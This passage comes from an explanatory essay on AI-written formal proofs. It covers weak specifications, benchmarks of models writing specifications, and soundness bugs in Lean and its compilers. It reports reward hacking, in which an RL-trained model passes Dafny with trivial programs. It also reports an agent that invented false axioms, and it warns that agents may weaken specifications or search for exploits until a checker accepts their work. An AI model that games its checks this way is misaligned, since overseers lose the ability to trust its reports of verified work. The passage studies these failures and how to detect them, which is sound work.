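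### Proofs too long to read

DeepMind announced that its proof is more than three million lines of Lean. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports 6.5 million lines, with 1.2 million about the protocol and 5.3 million about the machine instructions. Even the lower figure is 15 times the length of the original seL4 proof.

An October project by Anthropic and the verification company Theorem was larger still. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned existing fuzz tests into specifications and proved that 239 entry points would not crash under stated conditions. The proofs total 180 million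 lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), an average of about 750,000 per entry point.

The proofs show that the properties a fuzzer checks hold for every input that meets the conditions, not only for the inputs it tries. The work also exposed bugs that fuzzing had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, required an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, far beyond what most fuzzers try. But a library can satisfy these specifications and still give wrong results, because most of them rule out crashes without defining the correct output.

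Length is a poor measure of what a proof establishes. CryptoProver's proof of one library, for example, has less than half as many lines as the human-written proof. Length matters mainly because it determines whether people can read the proof, and they clearly can't read the largest ones.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Alpöge thinks a printed version would be far too long for any human to check.

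Other people accepted the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they reached "full confidence" in it. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it closely. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof, so nobody had to read its 17 million lines.

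An owner can accept a proved program without reading its code or its proof, but someone still has to read the specification. The specification of a large program can run to thousands of lines and may be newly written, which makes it harder to check than a mathematical statement like the Riemann Hypothesis, which takes a few lines and has been studied for more than 160 years.

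## Specifications that are too weak, too strong or wrong

A specification is too weak if some wrong program satisfies it, and too strong if some right program violates it. It can be both if its author misunderstood the request. Suppose a user asks for duplicates to be removed from a list and wants every number that appears more than once gone entirely, but an AI system specifies that one copy of each should remain. For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the specification accepts a wrong answer, [1, 2, 3, 4], and rejects the right one, [1, 3, 4]. The AI system can then write a program that does the wrong thing and prove that it meets the specification. Trying the program on [1, 2, 3] wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both readings give the same result for lists without repeats.

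### Missing requirements

More often, the author understands the task but leaves something out. Lahiri gives an example that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, for a function that returns the elements two arrays, a and b, have in common. In simplified notation, it has two conditions:

```
for every x:  x is in the result  ==>  x is in a and in b
no element occurs twice in the result
```

The symbol `==>` means "implies". Neither condition requires the result to contain anything, so a program that always returns the empty list satisfies both. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". Changing `==>` to `<==>`, which means "if and only if", repairs it:

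```
for every x:  x is in the result  <==>  x is in a and in b
```

The repaired specification also requires the result to contain every element that appears in both arrays. If a is [1, 2, 3] and b is [2, 3, 4], the original specification accepts five results: [], [2], [3], [2, 3] and [3, 2]. The repaired one accepts only the last two, and a user who cares about order needs a further clause to choose between them.

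Advice on avoiding such mistakes can contain the same kind of omission. *The Specification Spectrum*, a blog post that recommends property-based testing for AI-written code, gives the example of a sorting test that checks only whether the result is in order, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass.

The round-trip theorem for lean-zip, Claude's conversion of the zlib compression library, also has a gap, because programs that only copy their input satisfy it. They would also satisfy the round trips for raw DEFLATE and gzip that de Moura lists in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*. A round trip also doesn't show that other programs can read the compressed files, since the theorem would still hold if the compressor added 1 to every byte and the decompressor subtracted it.

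Requiring the compressed data to be shorter than the original would rule out copying, but it is too strong because no lossless compressor can shorten every input. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter outputs, counting the empty one, so two inputs would have to share an output and the decompressor could not recover both. Requiring valid DEFLATE output is too weak, because the format allows uncompressed blocks. A workable specification could limit how much longer the output may be than the input, and the typical compression ratio could be measured separately.

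### Testing a specification

People can test a specification before anyone writes the program. Let T be a set of pairs (i, o), each with an input and a correct output, and let S(i, o) be true if the specification accepts output o for input i. Lahiri proposes two measures. First, the specification should accept every correct output:

S(i, o) is true for every (i, o) in T.

Second, it should reject outputs that someone has altered to make them wrong. If o′ is an altered version of o, the rejection rate is

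(number of altered pairs (i, o′) for which S(i, o′) is false) ÷ (number of altered pairs).

A specification that fails the first measure is too strong, and a low rejection rate suggests that it is too weak. (Lahiri calls the measures soundness and completeness, but several other papers use those words the other way round.)

In the example of common elements, the correct output is [2, 3], and four altered versions are [], [2], [2, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4]. Both specifications accept the correct output, but the original rejects only the last two altered versions, a rate of 50 percent, while the repaired one rejects all four. Lahiri applied such measures to a collection of Dafny specifications and found three with wrong labels and two with copy-and-paste inconsistencies, all of which human reviewers had missed.

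The rejection rate depends on the choice of alterations. The original specification would have scored 100 percent if nobody had tried removing elements. An altered output can also be acceptable. For example, the specification should reject [3, 2] only if the order matters.

A proof can settle a narrower question, which is whether the specification allows more than one result. Let P be the precondition and Q(x, y) the postcondition for input x and output y. The specification allows at most one result per input if, for all x, y and y′,

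P(x), Q(x, y) and Q(x, y′) together imply y = y′.

In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) check this by calling the function twice on the same input. Dafny uses only the function's specification for this proof, not its code, so if it can prove the two results equal, the specification allows only one result for each input. If the proof fails, their tool makes small changes to the function, or replaces its body with a trivial one, and looks for a version that still meets the specification but gives a different result on some input. Anyone can then rerun the two versions and confirm the difference.

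One example is a function that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given height. Its postcondition requires only that the result is not negative, so a program that always returns 0 passes. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462. The benchmark that contains this specification had labelled it strong.

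Silva and colleagues determined whether the specification allows exactly one result per input for 3,910 functions. They disagreed with 20 of the labels in Dafny-Synthesis, a collection of 218 hand-labelled functions. In 19 of the 20, reviewers had labelled a specification strong although it allowed more than one result. Some of these labels may be defensible, because the reviewers were judging whether the specification matched the task, and some tasks have several right answers. A specification can also allow exactly one result per input and still describe the wrong function.

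### Asking the user

Analyzing a specification alone cannot show which reading of "remove duplicates" the user had in mind. Each reading can be written as a specification that fully determines the result, and both specifications would fit the request. They give different results for an input such as [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], but only the user can say which result is right. Lahiri concludes that the user is the only test oracle for a specification. Existing code, documentation and tests provide evidence of what the user wants, but they may contain the same mistake or not cover the case. Users may not have considered the case until someone asks.

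Most users can judge whether an example is right, though few can read a Dafny postcondition. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, has a language model write several candidate programs for a request and then looks for inputs for which their outputs differ. It shows the user one of these inputs with a possible output and asks whether that output is right. For a request to find the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user answers no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. The tests that the user approves can also be used to check later versions.

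In a controlled study, 15 professional developers working on short benchmark tasks correctly judged whether AI-written code was right 84 percent of the time with TiCoder and 40 percent without it. They also reported less mental effort with TiCoder. The sample was small, but an improvement this large is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). The method only works when the candidate programs behave differently. If every candidate keeps one copy of each number, TiCoder has no basis for prompting the user about that choice. Generating enough varied candidates also takes a lot of computation when the program is large.

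### How well models write specifications

Early results on real software were promising but limited. Lahiri describes a 2024 experiment by Madeline Endres and colleagues, who had language models write postconditions from the natural-language descriptions of functions in large Java projects. The postconditions caught one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from such projects, including some that Daikon, an older tool, had missed. Daikon infers rules from what a program does when it runs, so it can treat a consistent bug as intended behaviour, whereas a language model can compare the code's behaviour with its description.

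Measuring full specifications is harder because someone has to decide whether each one is right. CLEVER, a 2025 benchmark of 161 tasks in Lean, compared each model's specification with a hidden reference and required a proof that the two were equivalent. Experts take a long time to write references, so *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests specifications on concrete examples instead. Its 581 tasks come from Codeforces, a programming competition site. An AI agent reads a problem and writes a precondition and postcondition in Verus, the verifier for Rust. The researchers extended Verus to run these specifications as ordinary code.

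Each specification has to pass four kinds of test. One simple problem, which the paper uses as an illustration, is to find the first position of a number k in a sorted list, counting from 0, or return −1 if k is absent:

| Mistake | Test that reveals it | Effect on the whole specification |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition requires each number to be greater than the last | It excludes the valid list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | Too weak: a program may fail on lists with repeats |
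| The precondition allows unsorted lists | It admits [3, 2, 3] | Too strong: a correct program may rely on the list being sorted |
| The postcondition doesn't allow −1 | It rejects −1 when k is 24 and the list doesn't contain it | Too strong: no program can satisfy it |
| The postcondition allows any position where k occurs | It accepts position 3 for k = 20, which first occurs at position 1 | Too weak: a program may return a later position |

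A mistake in a precondition has the opposite effect from the same mistake in a postcondition. A stricter precondition lets more programs pass, because they have to handle fewer inputs.

Many of the tests come from "hacks", inputs competitors devised to break one another's programs after those programs had passed the official tests. When a hack succeeds, the broken program's output becomes an example of a wrong answer. These outputs reflect mistakes people made, which randomly altered outputs may not. The average task had 234 tests, and agents saw only three of them, none with an invalid input or a wrong output.

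| Model | Passed all tests that the specification should accept | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Three open models | 24.8–31.8% | 21.5–25.5% |

GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell the most when the tests also included invalid inputs and wrong outputs, which means many of its specifications were too permissive. The open models failed largely because their specifications did not compile. For at least 86 percent of the tasks, some model passed every test, so only a few of the failures were due to tasks the software couldn't handle.

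Writing the specification was often harder than writing the program. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems with a single right answer per input for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. The same model solved 153 of them (82 percent) in ordinary Python. When judging its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that tests had shown to be wrong. Newer models would probably score higher, but competition problems are also unusually easy to specify because they state the limits on the input and give examples, which typical requests to a coding agent don't.

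In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had several AI systems write specifications and proofs for 762 existing programs. Verus accepted 7,081 of the results, but 23.6 percent of those failed at least one test on concrete inputs and outputs. One specification was for a function that picks the shortest of several lists. It required the result to have the right length but did not require it to be one of the lists, so given [1, 2] and [3], it accepts [9].

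Verus could prove equivalence to the reference for only 63.2 percent of the specifications that passed all the available tests. The rest may still be correct, because a failed proof attempt doesn't establish a difference, and sometimes the reference was at fault. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious references and judged 36 of them likely to be defective. When they restored a missing requirement to one reference, 10 of the 11 specifications that had failed the comparison were equivalent to the corrected version.

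A higher acceptance rate by the verifier didn't reliably mean better specifications. Verus accepted 24 percentage points more of DeepSeek-Reasoner's results than of Llama's, but the two models showed no clear difference in how often their specifications matched the reference. A company that chooses a coding agent by the share of programs it verifies could therefore get more proofs without getting better guarantees.

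### Passing the verifier with a trivial program

Training a model on whether a verifier accepts its programs directly rewards it for exploiting weak specifications. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a small open model to write Dafny programs for given specifications. A program received the highest reward if Dafny proved it correct and partial credit if it only compiled. On tasks held back from training, the average reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent of the maximum.

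Tan then read the model's answers to five of these tasks. In one, a problem about packing cowbells, the postcondition was only `result >= 0`, and the model's program returned 0. In another, the specification contained a function that calculated the answer, and the model's program called it. That program is correct, but the model didn't have to work out an algorithm to write it.

He next filtered a larger collection of tasks, using Claude Opus 4.5 to find specifications that were unfaithful, gave away the solution or were too easy. This removed about half the tasks. A new training run on the rest peaked at 24.7 percent and ended at 9.7 percent. The drop from the earlier run doesn't measure how much of that run's reward came from exploitation, because the remaining tasks were also harder and came from more sources. Five tasks are too few to estimate a rate.

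*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) gives a rough estimate for a different set of tasks, based on inspecting five random successes for each language and task source. About 9 percent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 percent were poor translations of the originals. Models sometimes gave trivial solutions to the weak specifications. These programs meet the specifications they were given, but counting them as successes overstates how well the models can program.

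Models that write their own specifications seem to omit requirements more often than they write trivial specifications. *Re:Form* (2025), a study of training models to write specifications in Dafny, analysed 115 failures. Sixty involved specifications that were too weak, 51 involved specifications that Dafny could not verify, and only 4 involved trivial ones.

An assumption can have the same effect as a weak specification. CryptoProver's earlier agent invented false axioms to complete its proofs, but a badly designed prompt can also introduce assumptions without any attempt to cheat. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing system for writing verified Python programs, with Claude Opus 4.7 as its model. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of its attempts at HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, but 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no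 postcondition. The expected answers appeared in `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes are true during a proof and checks only when the program runs. Given those assumptions, Dafny had established that the programs would finish and avoid certain errors, but not that their answers were right. The model was following the example in its prompt, which had no postcondition either.

Vempaty and colleagues' system requires at least one postcondition to refer to a separately written specification. That specification could be a condition that is always true, so the requirement is easy to meet without specifying anything. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5 percent and 14.8 percent of the system's verified programs failed hidden tests. Weak or mistaken specifications are a likely cause, though errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust would also cause failures.

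Specifications written by experts for real systems can have similar gaps. Silva and colleagues describe a test of IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny. The program discards repeated requests, so that a request sent twice takes effect only once. When researchers disabled this feature, the program still passed verification because the specification didn't require it. In a payment system, such a fault could charge a customer twice. A later tool, IronSpec, found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and each bug let an incorrect program pass.

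Any owner can easily test a specification by deliberately breaking the verified program and running the proof again. The change should be one that users would notice. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't cover that behaviour. Before letting an agent work on the task, owners can also check whether a program that does nothing useful, such as one that always returns 0, can be proved to meet the specification. For a fair test, the agent must be allowed to change the proof but not the specification, since a proof can fail simply because its steps no longer fit the changed code.

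### What a failed proof can reveal

Proving can expose wrong assumptions that tests share with the code. Suppose someone specifies a search for k in a list but forgets to require that the list is sorted. If the middle element is smaller than k, the program ignores everything before it. The proof fails at this step because k could be in the ignored part of an unsorted list. This failure shows the author which assumption is missing, whereas the program would pass a test suite containing only sorted lists.

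A proof attempt can fail because the program is wrong, the specification is too strong, or the prover didn't find a proof that exists, and the failure alone doesn't show which. In all three cases, an agent that can edit the specification can easily weaken it until the proof succeeds. For the search program, adding the precondition "the list is sorted" is a legitimate correction, but adding "the list has one element" would also make the proof succeed.

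There is no such warning when a wrong specification can be proved. The specification of common elements with `==>` is easier to prove than the repaired one because it requires less of the program. The proof also succeeds when the author has misread the request but written a program and specification that agree with each other. Specifications that are too weak are therefore more likely to go unnoticed than those that are too strong.

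Contradictory assumptions are an extreme case. If a precondition requires n to be both less than 0 and greater than 5, no input satisfies it, so every program meets the specification. Silva and colleagues check for this by having Dafny try to prove a false statement from the same assumptions. If Dafny succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other. If it fails, they may still be contradictory, because Dafny can't find every proof.

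Mistakes in the assumptions behind a proof can survive expert verification. Ilya Sergey's group at the National University of Singapore built Veil, a Lean-based tool for verifying protocols that run across several computers. One such protocol, Rabia, uses random choices to help computers agree on a value. According to de Moura, the group used Veil to prove that the computers never settle on different values and that the chosen values are valid, for any number of computers. In the process, they found an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification of Rabia that had gone unnoticed across two separate tools.

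De Moura doesn't explain what the inconsistency was. The new proofs succeeded, so the inconsistency doesn't show that the protocol itself was faulty, but it does show that using two tools is not enough to protect against a mistake in what people give them. Rerunning the earlier proofs would presumably have produced the same result, whereas restating the protocol and its assumptions for a different tool gave the new team a reason to examine each one. Veil can also produce a concrete sequence of events in which a property fails, which people can compare with what they meant the protocol to do.

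## What a proof takes on trust

A program can have a proof against exactly the right specification and still do the wrong thing on a computer. The proof is about a mathematical description of the program. It applies to the running program only if several other things also work correctly, and these make up the trusted computing base. Besides the specification, it usually has seven layers:

| Layer | What has to be true | A way to look for faults |
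|---|---|---|
| Kernel of the proof assistant | It accepts no false proof | Check the proof with an independently written kernel |
| Added axioms | Each one is true | List every axiom the proof uses |
| Translation into logic | The logical version behaves like the source code | Run both on the same inputs |
| Compiler | The machine instructions do what the source code says | Compare the results of several compilers |
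| Runtime, the support code that manages memory and files | It does this correctly | Fuzz it with sanitizers |
| Unverified neighbouring code | It passes on the right data and handles the results properly | Review, tests and fuzzing |
| Hardware | The processor, memory and disks work as described | Run the program on other machines |

Suppose a sorting function has been proved correct, but the code that reads the list from a file drops the last number. The user still gets a wrong answer. The file-reading code is outside the verification boundary, the line between code covered by proofs and code trusted without them.

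### Bugs in the kernel

A single kernel bug can let someone prove anything. Lean has a statement called False that should have no proof. If someone proves it, they can use ordinary logic to derive every other statement from it, including the claim that a function that always returns an empty list sorts correctly.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean accepted because of a bug. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Nobody has proved or disproved it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of False and reported the bug, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

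In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' explanation of the fault. Lean users can define a data type that appears inside another type, such as a tree made of a label and a list of smaller trees. To handle such a definition, the kernel generates an extra type. If the surrounding type had a parameter that its data never used, the kernel dropped the parameter without checking it, so the parameter could be a meaningless expression. Lean normally catches the mistake before the definition reaches the kernel, but a program can send definitions to the kernel directly.

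The false proof also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the dropped parameter, but the version that accepted the proof had an unrelated bug in how it checked expressions that take one field out of a record. The proof used such an expression, which nanoda wrongly accepted, in the one place that Lean's kernel didn't check. Nanoda's bug had been fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy wasn't affected. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

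Independent kernels therefore protect less well against an adversary than against accidents. Two kernels with unrelated bugs are unlikely to accept the same false proof by chance, but an author trying to get a false proof accepted can combine a bug from each in one proof. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its handling of data types is a port of the official code.

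AI-assisted searches have found several more bugs. Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, found one that a malicious program could exploit from inside the same process as the kernel, according to Lean's release notes for 22 July. By 10 August, Lean's notes listed five confirmed soundness bugs, including that one and the Collatz bug. Two of the five could also let an invalid proof past comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted authors.

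Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove False, according to Lean's notes for 21 August:

- The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition, and its test can miss some equalities. It might recognise that a equals b and b equals c, but not that a equals c. Because it stored earlier answers in groups, it would accept a = c only if it had already compared the other pairs. An OpenAI agent wrote two exploits based on this inconsistency, and nanoda rejected both.
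- The kernel mishandled some expressions when it checked whether they were propositions. This let an author extract ordinary data from something that should only have served as a proof. Nanoda accepted the false proof too.
- Lean's runtime counts the references to each object with a 32-bit counter. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make the counter overflow, so that the kernel used memory the runtime had already freed. Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected.

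The bug in the reference counter shows that even the kernel depends on the layers below it. The same update required a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, because bugs in older versions could produce wrong conclusions in Lean.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and a search with Claude found seven in Rocq's kernel. Lean's September notes point out that Selsam's three exploits need deliberately constructed input, so an honest author is very unlikely to trigger them. That is less reassuring when the author is an AI agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts its work.

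### Axioms and compiled calculations

Mathematics in Lean normally relies on three standard axioms, and the command `#print axioms` lists the ones a theorem uses. An author can add others, sometimes for speed, because the kernel is slow at large calculations. `native_decide` runs compiled code instead and adds an axiom stating that the result is right. The theorem then also depends on the compiler.

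In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits used this to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, which is true but extremely hard to prove (Anthropic's formal proof has 13 million lines). *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the company found a fault in a Lean function that extracts a slice of text while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. If a program asks for one byte at an enormous position, the function's logical definition gives the empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. Lean could therefore prove both that the slice was empty and that it contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". That contradiction is enough to prove Fermat's theorem or its opposite.

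The kernel worked correctly here, since it accepted only what followed from the added axiom. `#print axioms` listed that axiom with the three standard ones, so anyone who read the output could see that the proof depended on compiled code. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report, and another contributor corrected the remaining mismatch five days after it.

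An axiom list only helps if it is complete. In *soundness bug*, Carneiro (2023) wrote a function that reads a random byte and returns true or false depending on its value. A proof could evaluate the function twice and derive a contradiction if it returned false the first time and true the second. This worked in about a quarter of attempts, and `#print axioms` reported that the contradiction used no axioms. He suggested turning the compiled evaluation into an axiom so it would appear in the list.

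### Translators and compilers

Some verifiers analyse a translation of the source code. CopilotVerifier, for example, uses the Clang compiler to translate C programs into a lower-level form and proves properties of that form. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) acknowledges that a Clang bug could make the verifier unsound. The verifier's developers consider the risk small because Clang is well tested and the programs use only a simple part of C.

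The best evidence about compilers comes from Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Researchers at the University of Utah compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. By 2011 they had reported 325 bugs, and they had found some in every compiler they tried, including the verified compiler CompCert. One of CompCert's bugs affected this function:

```c
int bar (unsigned x) {
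    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The value of `(1 && x)` is either 0 or 1, and −1 is less than either, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1. CompCert's version returned 0 because it compared the two sides as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. This bug and five similar ones were in CompCert's front end, which had not been proved correct. Two other bugs arose because the formal description of a PowerPC processor left out the size limit on a number. The assembler, a separate program, caught the mistake.

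Csmith found errors in the optimisers of all the other compilers, but about six years of processor time turned up none in CompCert's optimiser, which had a proof. CompCert's developer then extended the proofs to more of the front end. Regehr, one of the Csmith researchers, later ran a million random programs through each of two newer versions of CompCert and found no bugs. In the second run he found none in GCC or Clang either, so by then this kind of test could no longer show any advantage for the verified compiler.

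*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes how a control system for nuclear plants uses CompCert, a verified C compiler. The system's engineers avoid the compiler's unproven extensions. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) points out that no verified compiler covers Rust, which doesn't yet have a complete formal definition.

*Proving the Wrong Program* studies zero-knowledge virtual machines, which run a program and produce cryptographic evidence that they ran it correctly. The evidence is about the compiled program, so a compiler bug can lead to valid evidence for a result that the source code should never give. More than half of the compiler bugs that the researchers reproduced from Rust also occurred on each of these machines. The paper recommends compiling each change with more than one compiler, including one with the latest fixes. A proof about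 the machine instructions themselves, such as Google DeepMind's proof about Signal, holds even if the compiler is faulty or someone has tampered with it.

### Fuzzing a verified program

Lean-zip, Claude's conversion of the compression library zlib, has a theorem that compressing and then decompressing data gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April 2026 post by the blogger kirancodes, describes using a Claude agent to attack lean-zip. The agent received the code without its theorems and documentation, so that it wouldn't find out the code was verified and give up. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, used sanitizers and other analysis tools, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand. In 105,823,818 runs it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

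It did find two other faults, one of them in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. The 64-bit sum can wrap around, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes reserved only 23, and the program could then write far past the end of that memory. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false, enormous size listed for its contents could trigger this. Every version of Lean up to then had the fault, but a program is at risk only if an attacker can influence how much memory it requests.

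The other fault was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files and wasn't covered by any theorem. The parser tried to allocate as much memory as the header specified without checking the size, so a tiny file whose header gave a size of several exabytes crashed the program. The standard `unzip` program first compares the size in the header with the actual file.

The clean result for the rest of lean-zip is a weaker test of its proofs than it seems. Lean is designed to prevent memory errors in ordinary code even without proofs, and the agent itself gave much of the credit to Lean's type system. Crashes and sanitizer reports also don't show whether decompressed data is correct, which is what the theorem is about. The two faults are more informative because both are in code that the theorem takes for granted.

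### The dispute over libcrux

Cryspen, a company that develops verified cryptography, maintains the Rust libraries libcrux and hpke-rs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in them that formal verification had not prevented. Nine were in unverified code. One of these mixed up the order of bytes on some machines and made Signal's new quantum-resistant encryption fail to decrypt messages.

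*On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography*, from Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, gives more detail about several faults. In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys from the same starting data on two kinds of Arm computer. On processors without built-in instructions for SHA-3, a standard way to compute hashes, libcrux used unverified replacement code that passed on the wrong values. Neither kind of computer gave any warning.

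Another fault was in hpke-rs, which numbers the messages it encrypts and must never reuse a number. It stored the number in 32 bits but only checked whether it had reached 2⁹⁶ − 1, which is too large to fit in 32 bits. After about 4.3 billion messages the count would return to zero, and an attacker could begin to recover the contents. In a third case, a verified decryption function correctly reported an error for a damaged message, but the unverified code around it crashed. The next line would have handled the error correctly, but it was commented out.

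The other four of Kobeissi's thirteen vulnerabilities are harder for Cryspen to explain, because they were in the verified specifications and proofs. They include a wrong constant, a missing step in a calculation, a false proof about how the program stores data, and a wrong specification of multiplication. Proofs for one family of Intel instructions were unsound because they took the multiplication specification as an axiom.

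Cryspen replied to the early criticism in February, before Kobeissi's paper reached its latest form in June. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, accepted that verified libraries have bugs and promised clearer documentation. He also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. The later findings contradict him only if "verified code" includes the specification, a distinction that matters little to users.

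Bhargavan's account of HACL*, an older library he helped create, gives a better idea of where faults occur. HACL* consists of about 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified code, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect it to different machines. In nine years its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the connecting code, which is only about 1 percent of the total, though he doesn't say exactly how many. He has an interest in the method's reputation. Symbolic Software, which publishes security audits and has its own cryptographic software, also has an interest in criticising a rival.

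### Three verified distributed systems

The most careful study of this pattern is older. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for faults in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These research systems keep copies of data on several computers and have proofs that the copies stay consistent. The study found 16 bugs:

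| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi expected a request to arrive in one piece, and its server crashed when the network delivered only part of it |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a Chapar program tested the wrong variable, so it always succeeded |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

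In Chapar, a correct proof rested on a false assumption. The algorithm requires a reliable network, but the connecting code used UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. When the network delivered an old update twice, the second copy could overwrite a newer value. One user could then see a reply to a request while another part of the system still showed the data from before the request.

The fault in IronFleet's build tool was in how it read Dafny's output, not in logic. Dafny printed one line with the number of errors it had found, and a second if the prover had crashed. The build tool read only the first line. When the prover crashed, that line showed zero errors, so the tool reported a pass, even if the program asserted something false. The faulty code was a few lines that searched a log for text, much like the code that made SWE-bench accept wrong changes.

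Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered and found none. Established systems without proofs had many. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, also had no bugs in its connecting code. Three prototypes are a small sample. The study also concentrated on the systems' own source code and specifications, so it may have missed faults in compilers or operating systems.

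Will Wilson of the testing company Antithesis says the company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found more defects in the code, according to Inc. Russia. Inc. Russia doesn't describe the defects, so they could have been in code that no proof covered. Wilson also notes that a proof doesn't protect against failing hardware. A proof normally assumes that memory returns the value the program stored, and it usually leaves out what an attacker can learn from the hardware's timing.

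Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* is about Raft, a protocol that helps several computers agree on the same data. The company believes that programs written without Raft's formal specification would have many times more bugs. But the specification covers only the core of the protocol, and programmers add their own assumptions when they turn it into working code.

### Judging a claim that software is verified

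Most of these failures were outside the verification boundary, and most of the rest were in specifications or checking tools. People may look harder for bugs in unverified code because they expect to find them there, but long, deliberate searches of CompCert's optimiser and the three distributed protocols found none. That is good evidence that proof works where people apply it. The word "verified" still deserves little weight on its own, because libcrux, lean-zip and Chapar could all use it while users ran into faults in the code next to the verified parts.

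Owners can reduce the number of things they trust. For proofs from an untrusted author, Lean's developers advise using the latest versions of both the official kernel and nanoda. Lean also has a public collection of independent kernels that anyone can add to, and a proof that some kernels accept and others reject points to a bug. *Lean4Lean* (2024) goes further by proving parts of a checker correct, which exposed one soundness bug. But that proof is written in Lean, so it also depends on a working kernel.

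Axiom lists are easy to produce, and an owner can have software reject any proof that uses an unapproved axiom. They can also easily test the whole verification system by giving it a program it should reject, on the same machines that will check the real one. This would have caught the fault in IronFleet's build tool. The connecting code also needs ordinary tests. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools that, for example, duplicate messages and interrupt disk writes, and these tools could automatically detect 13 of their 16 bugs.

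Developers can also publish the boundary by listing the modules that have proofs, the properties those proofs cover and the tools they depend on. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography as in libcrux, but the two projects differed in how clearly they documented what was verified and whether they reran the proofs automatically when the code changed. If AI agents revise a program every day, a boundary published last month may already be wrong. Bhargavan reports that Cryspen requires every change to pass the proofs before it merges, and every addition to state whether it is verified.

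## Security properties and attackers the specification leaves out

A program can meet its specification, on hardware that works as described, and still give an attacker what they want. Some security requirements are easy to specify. "Never read past the end of an array" is a condition on what the program does, so a verifier can check it, and memory-safe languages enforce it, mostly by checking array positions while the program runs. "Never reveal the key" needs a different kind of statement, because whether an output reveals the key depends on what the program would have done with another key. Other attacks rely on something nobody considered when writing the specification, so it doesn't rule them out.

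### Properties that need more than one run

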